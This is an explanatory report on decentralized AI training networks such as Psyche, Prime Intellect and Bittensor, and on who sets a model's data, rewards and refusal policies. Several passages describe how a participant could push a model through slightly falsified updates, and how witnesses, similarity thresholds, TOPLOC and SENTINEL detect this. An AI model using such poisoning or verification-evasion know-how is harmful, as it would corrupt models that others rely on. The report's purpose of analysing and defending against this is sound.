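# Who decides a model's values in decentralized AI training networks

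## What is a decentralized training network, and which decisions shape a model's values?

A decentralized training network trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model over the internet on computers owned by many independent parties. The large AI companies train their models in data centres, where fast dedicated cables connect the processors. A decentralized network instead uses graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning) belonging to cloud firms, research groups and hobbyists, and software assigns each machine a share of the work. Prime Intellect, Nous Research's Psyche and Bittensor are prominent examples.

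Ordinary internet connections used to be too slow for this, because the machines had to exchange results after every training step. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), that exchange leaves the processors busy only 6.25% of the time. Exchanging results once every 500 steps, as newer methods allow, raises the figure above 97%. By 2025, Prime Intellect and Nous Research had both used such methods to train models of around ten billion parameters on GPUs on different continents.

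The founders of these networks offer cheap computing, and they also say that spreading the work will keep a few companies from deciding how AI behaves. To judge that claim, readers need to know at which stages of making a model people decide its behaviour.

### How training gives a model its values

In this report, a model's values are what it tends to recommend, treat as an open question, or decline to do. If a user asks whether doctors should be allowed to help a dying patient end his life, one model might lay out both sides, another might argue for a position, and a third might refuse to discuss it.

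A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to make later predictions more accurate. After trillions of fragments, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given the question about assisted dying, it might continue with a sermon, a statute or a forum argument, depending on its training data.

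Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers often begin with written examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a task, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Kryś and colleagues explain that the model can easily run a thousand times in this stage for every update to its weights, whereas in pretraining every run brings an update. A machine that only generates answers needs less memory and can use a home internet connection. The stage that gives a model its assistant behaviour, including refusals, is therefore also the one best suited to a scattered network.

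A reward is based on a scoring rule that someone wrote beforehand. Developers call a set of tasks packaged with its scoring rule a reinforcement-learning environment. For an arithmetic problem, the rule can check whether the answer is correct. Questions about assisted dying have no answer key, so whoever writes the rule decides whether a balanced answer scores higher than a candid one, and whether a refusal scores higher than both.

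### The decisions

Seven decisions in a training run affect the model's values: the starting model, the data, the training objective, the refusal policy, who may join, when to stop, and what to release.

A run can start from random weights or from a model that another organisation has already trained. Starting from a trained model is much cheaper, but the new model inherits whatever habits the earlier developer trained into it. The choice of training data can also affect whose views the model is able to express. For its first run on Psyche, Nous Research used a multilingual web collection and left out some of the less common languages, according to *Democratizing AI*, its post on the network's architecture. The post says the company also passed over datasets made to raise test scores because it wanted a base model representative of humanity's creative output. That choice reflects a view about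 what a model is for, and another run creator could reasonably have held a different one.

The training objective determines which outputs count as better. In pretraining, better mostly means closer to the data, so the choice of data has the most influence; in post-training, the reward can favour almost anything. The refusal policy, which can include a decision to leave out refusal examples, is part of the post-training objective. It is listed separately here because developers often write it separately, as examples or grading instructions about what the model should refuse.

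The rules for joining a network matter for the model's values because a participant who sends in slightly false results may push the model in a direction that no one else agreed to. Nous Research acknowledges that how large this influence could be still needs study. Screening keeps some of these participants out, but it also gives the screener a say over who takes part.

Someone then has to decide when to end the training run. Some developers finish pretraining with annealing, a stage in which they train on selected data. Nous Research held that annealing makes a base model more usable but may make it somewhat less creative, and it planned to publish one version with the stage and one without. The last decision is what to release, and it determines how final the earlier decisions are. Anyone with enough computing power can redo the post-training if the base model is public, but people who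 get only a chat window have to accept the developer's refusals.

The run creator is the person or organisation that sets a run's model, data, objective and rules of entry. A compute contributor supplies processors to a run that someone else designed. The coordinator is the software that tracks participants and moves the run from step to step. It can run on a server or on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. A permissionless network admits anyone who meets its technical requirements, without an organiser's approval.

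### Three networks

Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann launched Prime Intellect in April 2024 with $5.5 million in venture capital from investors that included the crypto funds Distributed Global and CoinFund. Its founding announcement (Prime Intellect, 2024) described a future protocol with "crypto-economic building blocks" that would reward contributors. The business has since grown in another direction. In *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, Palazzolo classes it with the "neoclouds", firms that help app developers run open models, and reports a $1 billion valuation in July 2026. When Prime Intellect announced the funding round, it said it had raised $130 million in new money and had annualized revenue of more than $100 million. Kryś and colleagues had estimated in 2025 that the main decentralized-training startups had raised about $145 million between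 them.

The startup Nous Research publishes the Hermes series of language models and built Psyche. In April 2025 it raised $50 million, almost all from the crypto investor Paradigm, on top of $20 million in seed money. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) puts the valuation of its token, a unit of cryptocurrency that a network issues, at $1 billion. Some of the company's researchers at first opposed using a blockchain, but it later adopted Solana's to coordinate training runs and pay for idle GPUs, so that owners lend them, in cofounder Karan Malhotra's words, "less as a donation but more as a transaction".

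Bittensor is a blockchain network with its own token, TAO, and no single company behind it. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, according to Weiss (2025), in *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*; a 2023 presentation also lists Ala Shaabana as a founder. The network consists of subnets, markets that each have their own task, scoring rule and token. Miners do a subnet's work, validators score it, and miners earn according to their scores. A validator's influence grows with its stake, the tokens committed to it, so large holdings can bring influence as well as wealth. Weiss reports that in 2024 the investment firm Polychain held around $200 million of TAO and the crypto conglomerate Digital Currency Group around $100 million. Two foundations do work for the whole network. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token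 Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation develops the core protocol and the Opentensor Foundation handles events, announcements and community programmes. The Grid's directory entry *Opentensor Foundation* lists that foundation as a non-profit.

### "Distributed" and "decentralised"

A company that owns all the computers it uses can also train a model across several sites. Kryś and colleagues want policy writers to distinguish this from training on community networks, and propose a term for each. *Distributed* training uses physically distant pools of computers that a central entity coordinates. *Decentralised* training uses computers that a community provides, "without a central coordinating entity".

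They chart training runs by the number of parties contributing and the number of places where the computers are located. One party trained xAI's Grok 3 in one place, while OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone across many places. Many parties in many places contributed to Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1. The chart has a question mark for the remaining combination, many parties with their machines in one place.

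INTELLECT-1 fits the axes but not quite the written definition, which allows no central coordinating entity, because a company launched it. The paper seems to acknowledge this gap when it notes that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, though this was a stated goal. It also distinguishes two ways in which a network can stay centralised. The machines may synchronise the model through a single server, or an organisation may direct what each GPU does and monitor its status. A network could remove both and still train on data that one company picked, towards an objective that one company wrote. Neither the axes nor these two kinds of centralisation cover who chose the data or the reward.

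Almost nothing meets the strict definition, so from here on *decentralized training* means training one model over the internet on computers owned by several independent parties, regardless of who coordinates the run. This looser definition also leaves open the question of who has control, which the strict one would partly settle in advance.

### What the networks promise

Nous Research makes the claim about values most directly, arguing in its architecture post that when only large corporations can afford to develop advanced AI, the resulting systems will almost certainly follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'". Under the heading of alignment, it then promises models "that aren't controlled by any single entity". A companion post, *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, says that superintelligence cannot be left to "a few corporations and oligarchs".

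Prime Intellect similarly argued in its founding announcement that power over AI's future should be "open to anyone with the ability to contribute" rather than held by a few. It promised collective ownership and governance of models through its protocol, and said it was exploring ways to "align AI progress with collective human values". In a press release for the same launch, it said people could earn co-ownership by contributing compute, code, data, capital or expertise.

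*The Bittensor Delegates Charter*, signed by the Opentensor Foundation and other participants, is the most explicit of several texts on Bittensor. It calls excessive centralization the greatest risk that AI poses to humanity and calls for governance "in the hands of the many rather than the few". The signatories say AI needs protection even from their own total control. In the same paragraph, they pledge to oppose harmful uses of AI and to spread control over preferences like this one as widely as they can. These pledges can conflict, because if control does spread, the signatories can no longer guarantee that the majority will share their view of harm. The Blockworks filing criticizes centralized models for inheriting the "values, biases, and interests" of the corporations and governments behind them.

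These texts agree on who should not decide. They are vaguer about who should, and where they give an answer it is mostly "those who contribute", a different group from the people the models will affect. Rao's white paper, *Bittensor*, shows how much this choice can matter. It proposes a "collectively run intelligence market" whose objective is the sum Σ Lᵢ·sᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss of participant i (a measure of how badly its model does on data of its own choosing) and sᵢ is its stake. A participant with a hundred times the stake therefore counts a hundred times as much. Participants rank one another, and a participant's reward falls off steeply unless holders of more than half the stake trust it. The scheme explicitly assumes that no colluding group holds a majority. The white paper's design has no subnets, but the protocol now directs new TAO to subnets according to how much TAO holders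 have staked to each.

Two of the promises came with a rough timetable. The Opentensor Foundation (2023) said in a presentation that it aimed "to slowly release control of the protocol" as the network matured. Nous Research planned to screen the computers on its test network at first and open entry later. A fair test therefore has to allow for promises still in progress, at least if the organization is still making them.

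Prime Intellect has largely stopped promoting collective governance of AI. In March 2025, ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) described a company building a peer-to-peer protocol for the collective creation and sharing of open-source AI. Kryś and colleagues cite the company's post on that funding round as "$15m to build a peer-to-peer AI protocol". The post is now titled *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* and doesn't mention a peer-to-peer protocol. They also cite an article as "Decentralized training in the inference-time-compute paradigm", but Prime Intellect's June 2026 post list has "Distributed" in place of "Decentralized". In its 2026 funding text, Prime Intellect describes businesses that train models on their own products, and says that the company that owns this training loop "owns the model". This could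 still produce many models with different values, but Prime Intellect's customers would own them, and the company's pitch no longer mentions collective governance.

### Hardware, decisions and access

"Decentralized" can describe who owns the hardware, who makes the decisions, or who can access the result, and the networks' texts tend to switch between these meanings. For example, Nous Research's post lists three main actors in Psyche: the coordinator, the clients (the GPU machines that do the training) and the data provider. The list omits whoever chooses the model and the data, which has to happen before any of them can start. A few paragraphs later, Nous Research writes that "we combined" the datasets for the first run. The coordinator uses random numbers to assign slices of that data to the machines.

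A project can spread out its hardware without spreading out its decisions, or the reverse. BigScience, an open research collaboration that built a language model in 2021 and 2022, shared its decisions among many researchers but trained on one central machine. Bittensor's hardware is spread out, but people dispute whether control over its decisions is too. In April 2026 Sam Dare, founder of the subnet developer Covenant AI, left the network and accused Steeves of running "decentralization theatre" while keeping effective control of its governance. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied the accusation and said he had no power to suspend a subnet's rewards.

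A company can give others access to a model by publishing its weights, even if it shares neither its hardware nor its decisions. People it has never consulted can then change the model's behaviour. However, Kryś and colleagues note that running a large open model at scale takes specialised computers that most people cannot afford. Access is still how a network might bring about value pluralism, in which people can obtain, and do use, models that express different reasonable values. One organisation could choose every dataset and write every reward and still help to bring this about, if others can take its model and change it.

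## What does someone who contributes a GPU decide?

The networks' founding texts promise power to people who contribute, and lending a GPU is the most direct way to contribute. Someone who lends one decides whether to join a run, what hardware to offer and when to leave. During the run, the software assigns the machine its work and other machines check the results. How much power the owner has depends on how a single machine's work affects the model and on which other runs the owner could have joined.

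### Joining a run and receiving data

Suppose Ana owns a GPU and wants to help pretrain a model on Psyche. She can apply, but on the early test network Nous Research decided whom to admit. Once admitted, her machine waits until the coordinator has counted enough participants. It then downloads the current weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, or in pieces from other participants.

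Psyche divides a run into epochs, blocks of perhaps 500 training steps. During training, Ana's machine fetches the data that the coordinator has assigned to it using a random number called the seed. It calculates how the weights should change to predict that text better and sends a compressed version of the result to the other machines. Ana can keep her own copy of the training data, but the seed still determines which part her machine uses. When the epoch ends, she can leave or stay for the next one. Nous Research included these breaks partly so that owners could move their GPUs to better-paid work at short notice.

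*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run by Prime Intellect in which contributors supplied answers instead of weight changes. A contributor's machine registered itself and waited for an invitation from a central server. It then downloaded the latest weights and used them to attempt maths and programming problems. The contributor could not pick the problems, which the software derived from the machine's address, the training step and the number of results it had already submitted. A cluster of trusted computers used the answers to update the weights. Contributors' machines did most of the computing in the two main experiments, about 4.5 times as much as that cluster, but their owners did not choose the problems or the rewards.

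*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run by the startup Pluralis Research in which contributors had even less contact with the data. The system, Agora, split a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's machine held one of the middle five. Pluralis ran the first stage, which reads the text, and the last, which measures the prediction error, so contributors' machines received and returned lists of numbers rather than text. A Pluralis server decided which stage each machine would hold.

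### Why a home connection is fast enough

Avraham and colleagues estimate that a full exchange of results after every step would take tens of minutes on Ana's home connection. A data centre finishes a whole step in under a second. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the machines exchange results less often or send smaller messages.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before it reported anything. All machines start from the same weights, and each trains its own copy on its own share of the data. After H steps, each machine works out the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it ended with. The machines then average these differences:

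Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

Here k is the number of machines, θ stands for the shared starting weights, and θ₁ to θₖ are the weights each machine reached. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model, and every machine starts again from the result.

A model of 150 million parameters, trained on eight machines that exchanged results every 500 steps, reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Machines that exchanged results after every step reached 15.30 with the same amount of computing. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. Kryś and colleagues report that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run synchronised its machines about once every 38 minutes.

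Another DiLoCo experiment bears on whether contributors could choose their own training data. Douillard and colleagues sorted their dataset into clusters of similar text and gave each of the eight machines a different cluster. The final model was about as good as when every machine had a random sample, with a perplexity of 15.02 compared with 15.08 for the random samples. Averaging therefore seems to work even when participants bring different data, so Ana could in principle choose her own texts. A network that assigns texts does so for other reasons, one of which is that assigned work is easier to check.

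Psyche builds on DeMo, a method that makes each message smaller. In ordinary training across many GPUs, every machine shares its full gradient, a list with one desired change for every weight. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, work instead with momentum, a running average of recent gradients that optimizers use to smooth out differences between one batch of text and the next. Each machine keeps its own momentum and sends a small extract from it:

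1. The machine adds its new gradient to its momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks, typically of 64 by 64 numbers, and applies the discrete cosine transform. This rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, as JPEG compression does with images.
3. It keeps only the patterns with the largest coefficients, perhaps 8 out of 4,096, and sends those coefficients with their positions.
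4. It subtracts what it sent from its momentum, so that whatever it left out can build up and go out in a later step.
5. It averages the extracts from all machines, reverses the transform and changes its weights accordingly.

Each GPU sent 27.6 megabytes per step when DeMo, set to 8 patterns per block, was used to train a model of about 1.2 billion parameters, compared with 2,417 megabytes for a standard method. The DeMo model also scored slightly higher on three common tests.

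DisTrO is Nous Research's name for the family of optimizers that grew out of DeMo. For Psyche, Nous Research found that machines could leave out the size of each selected coefficient and send only its sign, plus or minus, which made the messages more than three times smaller again. Machines also begin the next step while the previous results are still travelling. The company sums up the method in one equation:

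w(t+1) = w(t) − ηQ(t)

The model's weights are w(t) at step t and w(t+1) after the update. The learning rate η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. Q(t) is the combined update, which each machine rebuilds from the compressed messages. Ana can influence the model only through Q(t), because the run's settings fix η and everyone already shares the same w(t).

### How much one contributor can change

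Suppose a training run averages updates from 50 machines, counting each equally. Ana dislikes the data assigned to her machine, so she trains on texts she chose instead. Her update makes up 2% of the average if the network accepts it. If the network rejects it, the other 49 updates determine the result.

Suppose that, for a single weight, the other 49 machines each compute a change of +1 and Ana's computes −1. The average is (49 − 1)/50 = 0.96 instead of 1. The main algorithm that Peng and colleagues give would reduce her influence further, because it keeps only the sign of each number in the combined momentum before it changes the weights. Both 0.96 and 1 become +1, so her −1 has no effect on that weight. She could change the result only where the other machines were almost evenly split.

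Two percent might still matter over a long training run. If the assigned data hardly mentions assisted dying and Ana's texts discuss little else, her updates could account for much of what the model learns about it. Her share also depends on how fast her GPU is, because Agora weights each machine by the number of text samples it has processed since the last round of averaging. Newcomers who join with outdated weights don't count toward the average during their first 500 steps. In the 50-machine example, someone who owned 25 of the machines would supply half the average.

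Contributors to INTELLECT-2 sent in answers to problems. Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems, so a contributor with a 2% share would supply about 82. The seed determined which problems they answered, and the run's own rule scored the answers, mainly on correctness, so two honest contributors with opposite political views would send in much the same work.

### How other machines check the work

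Psyche's coordinator randomly picks some participants as witnesses. Each witness records which results other machines have shared and sends that record to the coordinator. The record is a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item belongs to a set, with a small chance of a false positive. If too few witnesses report, training stops until participants regroup. These records can show that Ana's machine sent a result, but not that she computed it from the assigned data.

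Psyche's designers want to check machines' work by having two of them train on the same data and using software to compare the results. LambdaClass, an engineering company that helps develop Psyche, describes a similar check in its post *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, in which selected participants recompute another machine's training.

An exact comparison would reject honest contributors. Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. These differences build up over billions of operations. DisTrO adds more variation, because what each machine sends depends on its own slightly different copy of the model. Nous Research therefore proposed measuring how much honest machines normally differ and accepting results within that range.

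Nous Research combines three measures of similarity, since each misses some kinds of discrepancy. The Jaccard index divides the number of items that two results share by the number that appear in either. If two machines each select 8 wave patterns and agree on 6, they have selected 10 different patterns in total and score 6/10. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the values in the two results, and the Hamming distance counts the positions at which they differ.

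Nous Research admitted that a practical version of this was "still an open problem". The network rejects honest work if the accepted range is too narrow, but a range that is too wide lets a participant push the model steadily in one direction through small changes. The company had not yet measured how far the model could be pushed this way.

Answers are easier to check than weight changes. INTELLECT-2 checked them with TOPLOC, which uses hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. These depend on the weights, the prompt and the text so far. The contributor's machine stores a compact fingerprint of them for every 32 tokens, or fragments of text. A trusted validator then runs the finished answer through the official model and compares the fingerprints. This takes as little as a hundredth of the time it took to write the answer, because the validator can process the whole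 text at once. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that in experiments the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

Other checks in INTELLECT-2 confirmed that the machine had worked on the assigned problems and had not cut its answers short to save computation. When a file failed a check, the network expelled the contributor and "slashed" it, a blockchain term for taking away a deposit. Jaghouar and colleagues call the run permissionless, but the validators, the central server and the training cluster all had to be trusted. On Bittensor, validators also score contributors, under rules that differ between subnets.

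Checks on training itself have improved since Nous Research described the problem. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a method for catching offenders in runs where, as in Agora, different machines hold different stages of one model. In experiments with hundreds of machines, the method achieved F1 scores, which combine the share of accusations that were correct with the share of offenders caught, above 90%. *Verde*, from Gensyn, a startup that runs a market for computing power, addresses the variation between results from honest machines. Gensyn wrote a library that makes different kinds of hardware produce results identical to the last bit, so a checker can require an exact match.

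The 2026 Agora run relied heavily on controlling who could join. Pluralis's server could check that a newcomer was running unmodified software. Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow* describes how the server also tied each contributor to a Hugging Face account. It then issued a credential that soon expired unless Pluralis renewed it. Only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, and also say that it "was not decentralized". Even "permissionless" is a loose description, since Pluralis could withdraw access from anyone it no longer wanted.

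### Sabotage and dissent

These checks compare a contributor's result with what the assigned work should have produced, whatever the contributor's motive. If one person corrupts a model for fun and another trains on different texts because the official dataset leaves out her language, a network that checks well discards both results. In INTELLECT-2, TOPLOC would detect an instruction to answer more frankly that a contributor had slipped into the prompt.

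There are good reasons to accept this. Secretly altering the weights is a poor way to settle what a model should value, because the other 49 contributors don't know about it and can't respond, and whoever owns the most machines has the most influence. Checks also make a run creator's published description of the training more useful. Outsiders can examine a dataset for bias, but they learn little from this if some participants secretly trained on something else.

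Still, the checks enforce decisions regardless of who makes them. Neither Psyche's training cycle nor INTELLECT-2's has a step where contributors give their opinion of the data or the reward. A network could add one, such as a vote on the dataset before the run begins, and the same checks would then enforce the result.

A network could also let contributors train on their own data. Kryś and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of decentralized training, since people might contribute private data they would never give to an AI company. The DiLoCo result suggests that this need not reduce the model's quality. But a checker who repeats a contributor's work needs the same data, so a network that kept the data private would need another way to prevent sabotage.

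For now, small deviations may get through. *SENTINEL*'s theoretical analysis finds that undetected attackers have a negligible effect on convergence, so training still settles on a good model by the run's own objective. This is reassuring about sabotage but less so about values, because a model could converge well and still answer the question about assisted dying differently. Exact reproducibility would rule out small deviations, and with them a contributor's last way to change the model's values from inside a run.

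### Choosing a different run

Ana can also take her GPU elsewhere if she objects to a run. If enough contributors did the same, run creators would have a reason to pick data and objectives that people want to support. This only works if the available runs differ in ways contributors care about and run creators are worse off when contributors leave.

Psyche's test network opened with a single run, a 40-billion-parameter base model called Consilience. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* then announced several models to be trained in parallel. Some were ablations, experiments that vary one part of a training recipe, such as the mix of general, programming and maths data, to see what works best. Another run would train Hermes 4, an assistant, on top of a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous Research had picked the models and data for all the runs. The Hermes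 run gave contributors the clearest choice about values, because it would teach a model how to behave as an assistant. They could contribute to it or stay away, but the announcement included no second version with a different refusal policy.

Contributors had less choice elsewhere. The two main INTELLECT-2 experiments trained the same starting model on maths and programming, and differed in the target length of the model's reasoning before it answered. At Pluralis, contributors could join only one current run, and many could not join it. Pluralis Research's *quick start* told them to use a computer in North America, because the run needed fast connections between participants and routinely rejected machines outside the region. A contributor in Kenya, for example, would have had to rent a machine on another continent.

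People could move between networks, which gave them some choice, but these runs differed mostly in size, skills and training method. None let contributors choose, for example, between a model that argues for a position on assisted dying and one that lays out both sides.

One person leaving has little effect, because engineers have designed these systems to keep running when machines leave. Over 40 days, Agora recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures from a pool of 330 contributing machines, and its speed held up. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reroutes work around a machine that crashes in the middle of a training step. Such designs make cheap, unreliable hardware usable and also make each contributor replaceable.

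Psyche stops training when participation falls below a set minimum, so a large group of contributors could halt a run by boycotting it, at least until the run creator found other machines. A cloud company that supplied most of the GPUs could negotiate over the data before it joined. Hobbyists would have to organise first and make their reasons known, because a run creator who sees a machine disconnect cannot tell whether its owner objected to the dataset or found a better-paid job for the GPU.

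Psyche's software can coordinate several runs at once, and Nous Research hopes many groups of researchers will eventually use it to test ideas in parallel. If those groups disagreed about what a model should value, contributors could give their GPUs to the groups they agreed with. But they would still be choosing among runs other people had designed, and someone with a hundred GPUs could give a hundred times as much support as someone with one.

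## Who chose the data, objectives and release of Prime Intellect's INTELLECT models?

Thirty sponsors lent machines to train Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, and anyone with a suitable GPU could help train INTELLECT-2. For INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a single cluster. If spreading out the hardware also spreads out the decisions, outsiders should have had more say over the first two models than over INTELLECT-3.

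| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Starting point | Random weights | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from Z.ai |
| Hardware | Up to 14 machines on three continents | A trusted cluster plus contributors' machines | One cluster of 512 GPUs |

### Sponsors and data in INTELLECT-1

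Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens in 42 days, and anyone could follow the run on a public dashboard. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) thank 30 "compute sponsors", including companies such as Hugging Face and people identified only by online handles. The sponsors supplied machines with H100s, data-centre GPUs that few hobbyists own. The report gives no criteria for admitting sponsors, but all the machines shared a private network, so someone presumably had to admit each one.

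The research team picked the training data, and the sponsors lent their machines to the run. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, made up 55% of the mix and computer code 20%. The rest came from two general web collections and a set of mathematical pages. For the last fifth of the run, the team raised FineWeb-Edu to 80% and dropped the mathematical pages and one of the general collections. By then the model was predicting code much better than prose, so the team gave more weight to text it still predicted less well.

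That is a technical reason, but the change may still have affected the model's values. Training data made up mostly of educational pages probably contains more textbook-style discussions of assisted dying than forum arguments about it.

Sponsors had some collective influence over when training stopped. The researchers held the learning rate constant for most of the run, partly so that they could decide later how many tokens to train on, based on how much computing power people contributed. Someone who lent more machines could therefore help the model train for longer. Sponsors could also disrupt training by leaving together. When 4 of 12 machines dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

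A smaller group produced the assistant version after the distributed phase. Three of the report's twelve authors worked at Arcee AI, whose post-training tools the team used. The team first ran 16 rounds of training on example answers, then 8 rounds of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the preferred answer in each pair. Finally, it made 16 merges, each combining the weights of several candidate models. Jaghouar and colleagues write that the preference stage was meant partly to "align the model with human preferences", but they don't say whose preferences these were.

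Much of the teaching material came from other companies' models. The team trained INTELLECT-1 to match the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each possible next token, and took example answers from datasets by Microsoft, the Allen Institute for AI and others. These organisations had no formal part in the run, but their choices may have shaped how INTELLECT-1 talks to users more than any sponsor's choices did.

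Arcee AI and Hugging Face both lent machines for INTELLECT-1 and had employees listed as authors on its report, which is the closest contributors came to having a say in the model. They seem to have got this position through their staff and expertise, because sponsors that supplied only machines appear only in the acknowledgements.

### The objective of INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 had looser entry rules than INTELLECT-1 but drew many of the same contributors. Jaghouar and colleagues name 18 compute contributors in the INTELLECT-2 report, and eight of those names also appear among INTELLECT-1's sponsors. One handle, "jackminong", matches an author's name.

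Prime Intellect's choice of starting model probably shaped INTELLECT-2's values more than anything that happened during the training run. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a finished reasoning model that had been through reinforcement learning, so INTELLECT-2 began with whatever refusal habits Alibaba had trained into it. Prime Intellect's researchers picked QwQ-32B because they considered it the best reasoning model in its class, even though it was less stable in training than a rival model of the same size.

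They also wrote the reward. The model practised on 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming problems, and each answer earned

reward = task score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

The task score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program must pass every test to count as correct, because partial credit might have encouraged the model to memorise the publicly known tests. The second term penalises answers that miss the token length requested in the prompt.

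Prime Intellect's researchers decided how to weigh correctness against keeping to the target length when they set the penalty at 0.0003 per excess token. A correct answer 1,000 tokens over its target scores 0.7, and one 4,000 tokens over scores −0.2, below the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly the right length. The reward has no term for tone, political balance or refusals.

A narrow reward can still affect behaviour outside its subject. INTELLECT-2 scored 81.5 on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, while QwQ-32B had scored 83.4. Jaghouar and colleagues think training only on maths and programming probably caused the drop. A two-point drop on one test is weak evidence, but it suggests that contributors who thought they were improving a model's maths may also have made it slightly worse at following instructions.

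### Did the training change much?

The gains were small too. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on the 2024 edition of AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B. On the 2025 edition the difference was 0.1. The model also did not learn to keep to its target lengths in the time available.

Kryś and colleagues go further, writing that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than its starting model. They cite Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), but that paper's main results table covers only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so this report attributes the claim about INTELLECT-2 to Kryś and colleagues. They leave open whether the cause was decentralized training or a wider problem with reinforcement learning.

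The experiments on smaller models give reasons to doubt the official gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. One more correct answer on a 30-question test adds 3.3 points, more than INTELLECT-2's whole gain on AIME 2024. They also retested models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small model that could already reason, and most showed no meaningful improvement. INTELLECT-2 also began as a model that could already reason, although with 32 billion parameters its scores may well be steadier.

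Two weeks of training barely improved INTELLECT-2's maths, which the reward targeted directly, so that training is unlikely to have changed its answers about assisted dying very much. On questions like that, the model probably still behaves like Alibaba's, though the report includes no test of this.

### Data from contributors' machines

Prime Intellect also used outside machines to generate data. In February 2025, it released SYNTHETIC-1, two million "collaboratively generated" reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions to problems). SYNTHETIC-2 followed in July with four million.

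The reasoning traces in SYNTHETIC-1 came from DeepSeek-R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Contributors to this "collaboratively generated" dataset supplied GPUs to run that model rather than their own thinking. Two million traces produced this way can therefore be less varied in outlook than a few thousand answers that different people wrote themselves.

Prime Intellect reused programming problems, and possibly other material, from both collections in later models. INTELLECT-2 used coding tasks that the company had prepared for SYNTHETIC-1, and INTELLECT-3's coding tasks drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2. Neither collection appears by name among the example answers that the company used to fine-tune INTELLECT-3.

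### INTELLECT-3's teachers

INTELLECT-3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for any one token. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that Prime Intellect trained it for two months on 512 H200s, a newer data-centre GPU than the H100. The company started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. It had built INTELLECT-2 from a finished assistant, but this time it had to train the assistant behaviour itself.

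Most of that behaviour came from DeepSeek. The first round of fine-tuning used about six million examples from two public collections, one by NVIDIA and the other by a group called AM. DeepSeek-R1 had written the reasoning in both. About 16% of the examples were general conversation, but they were short and made up only about 4% of the text. Most of the rest was maths, programming and science.

The tone of INTELLECT-3's answer to a question about assisted dying probably depends heavily on that small share of conversations, and so on DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model avoided certain political subjects in those conversations, INTELLECT-3 may have learned to avoid them too. In a second round of fine-tuning, which taught INTELLECT-3 to use tools, the team kept only English-language content.

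Reinforcement learning then covered maths, science, programming, logic puzzles, web research and fixing real software. The team took these tasks from its Environments Hub, a public collection of training environments, and adjusted the mix to balance performance across subjects. Software or a second model could check whether an answer was right, so the reward again favoured correctness rather than any opinion.

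Z.ai has published its own assistant built on the same base model as INTELLECT-3. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 82.0 for Z.ai's assistant, and also scored higher on the other five tests in the report. Because they share a base, any difference between the two models comes from post-training. Senghaas and colleagues compare only the models' skills, but a researcher could ask both the same contested questions to see how far Prime Intellect's decisions changed the model's values.

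### Why the company went back to one cluster

Neither the technical report nor the launch post, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025), explains why the company stopped using contributors' machines. The change is surprising because six months earlier Jaghouar and colleagues had expected the methods behind INTELLECT-2 to lead to models with hundreds of billions of parameters trained on scattered hardware.

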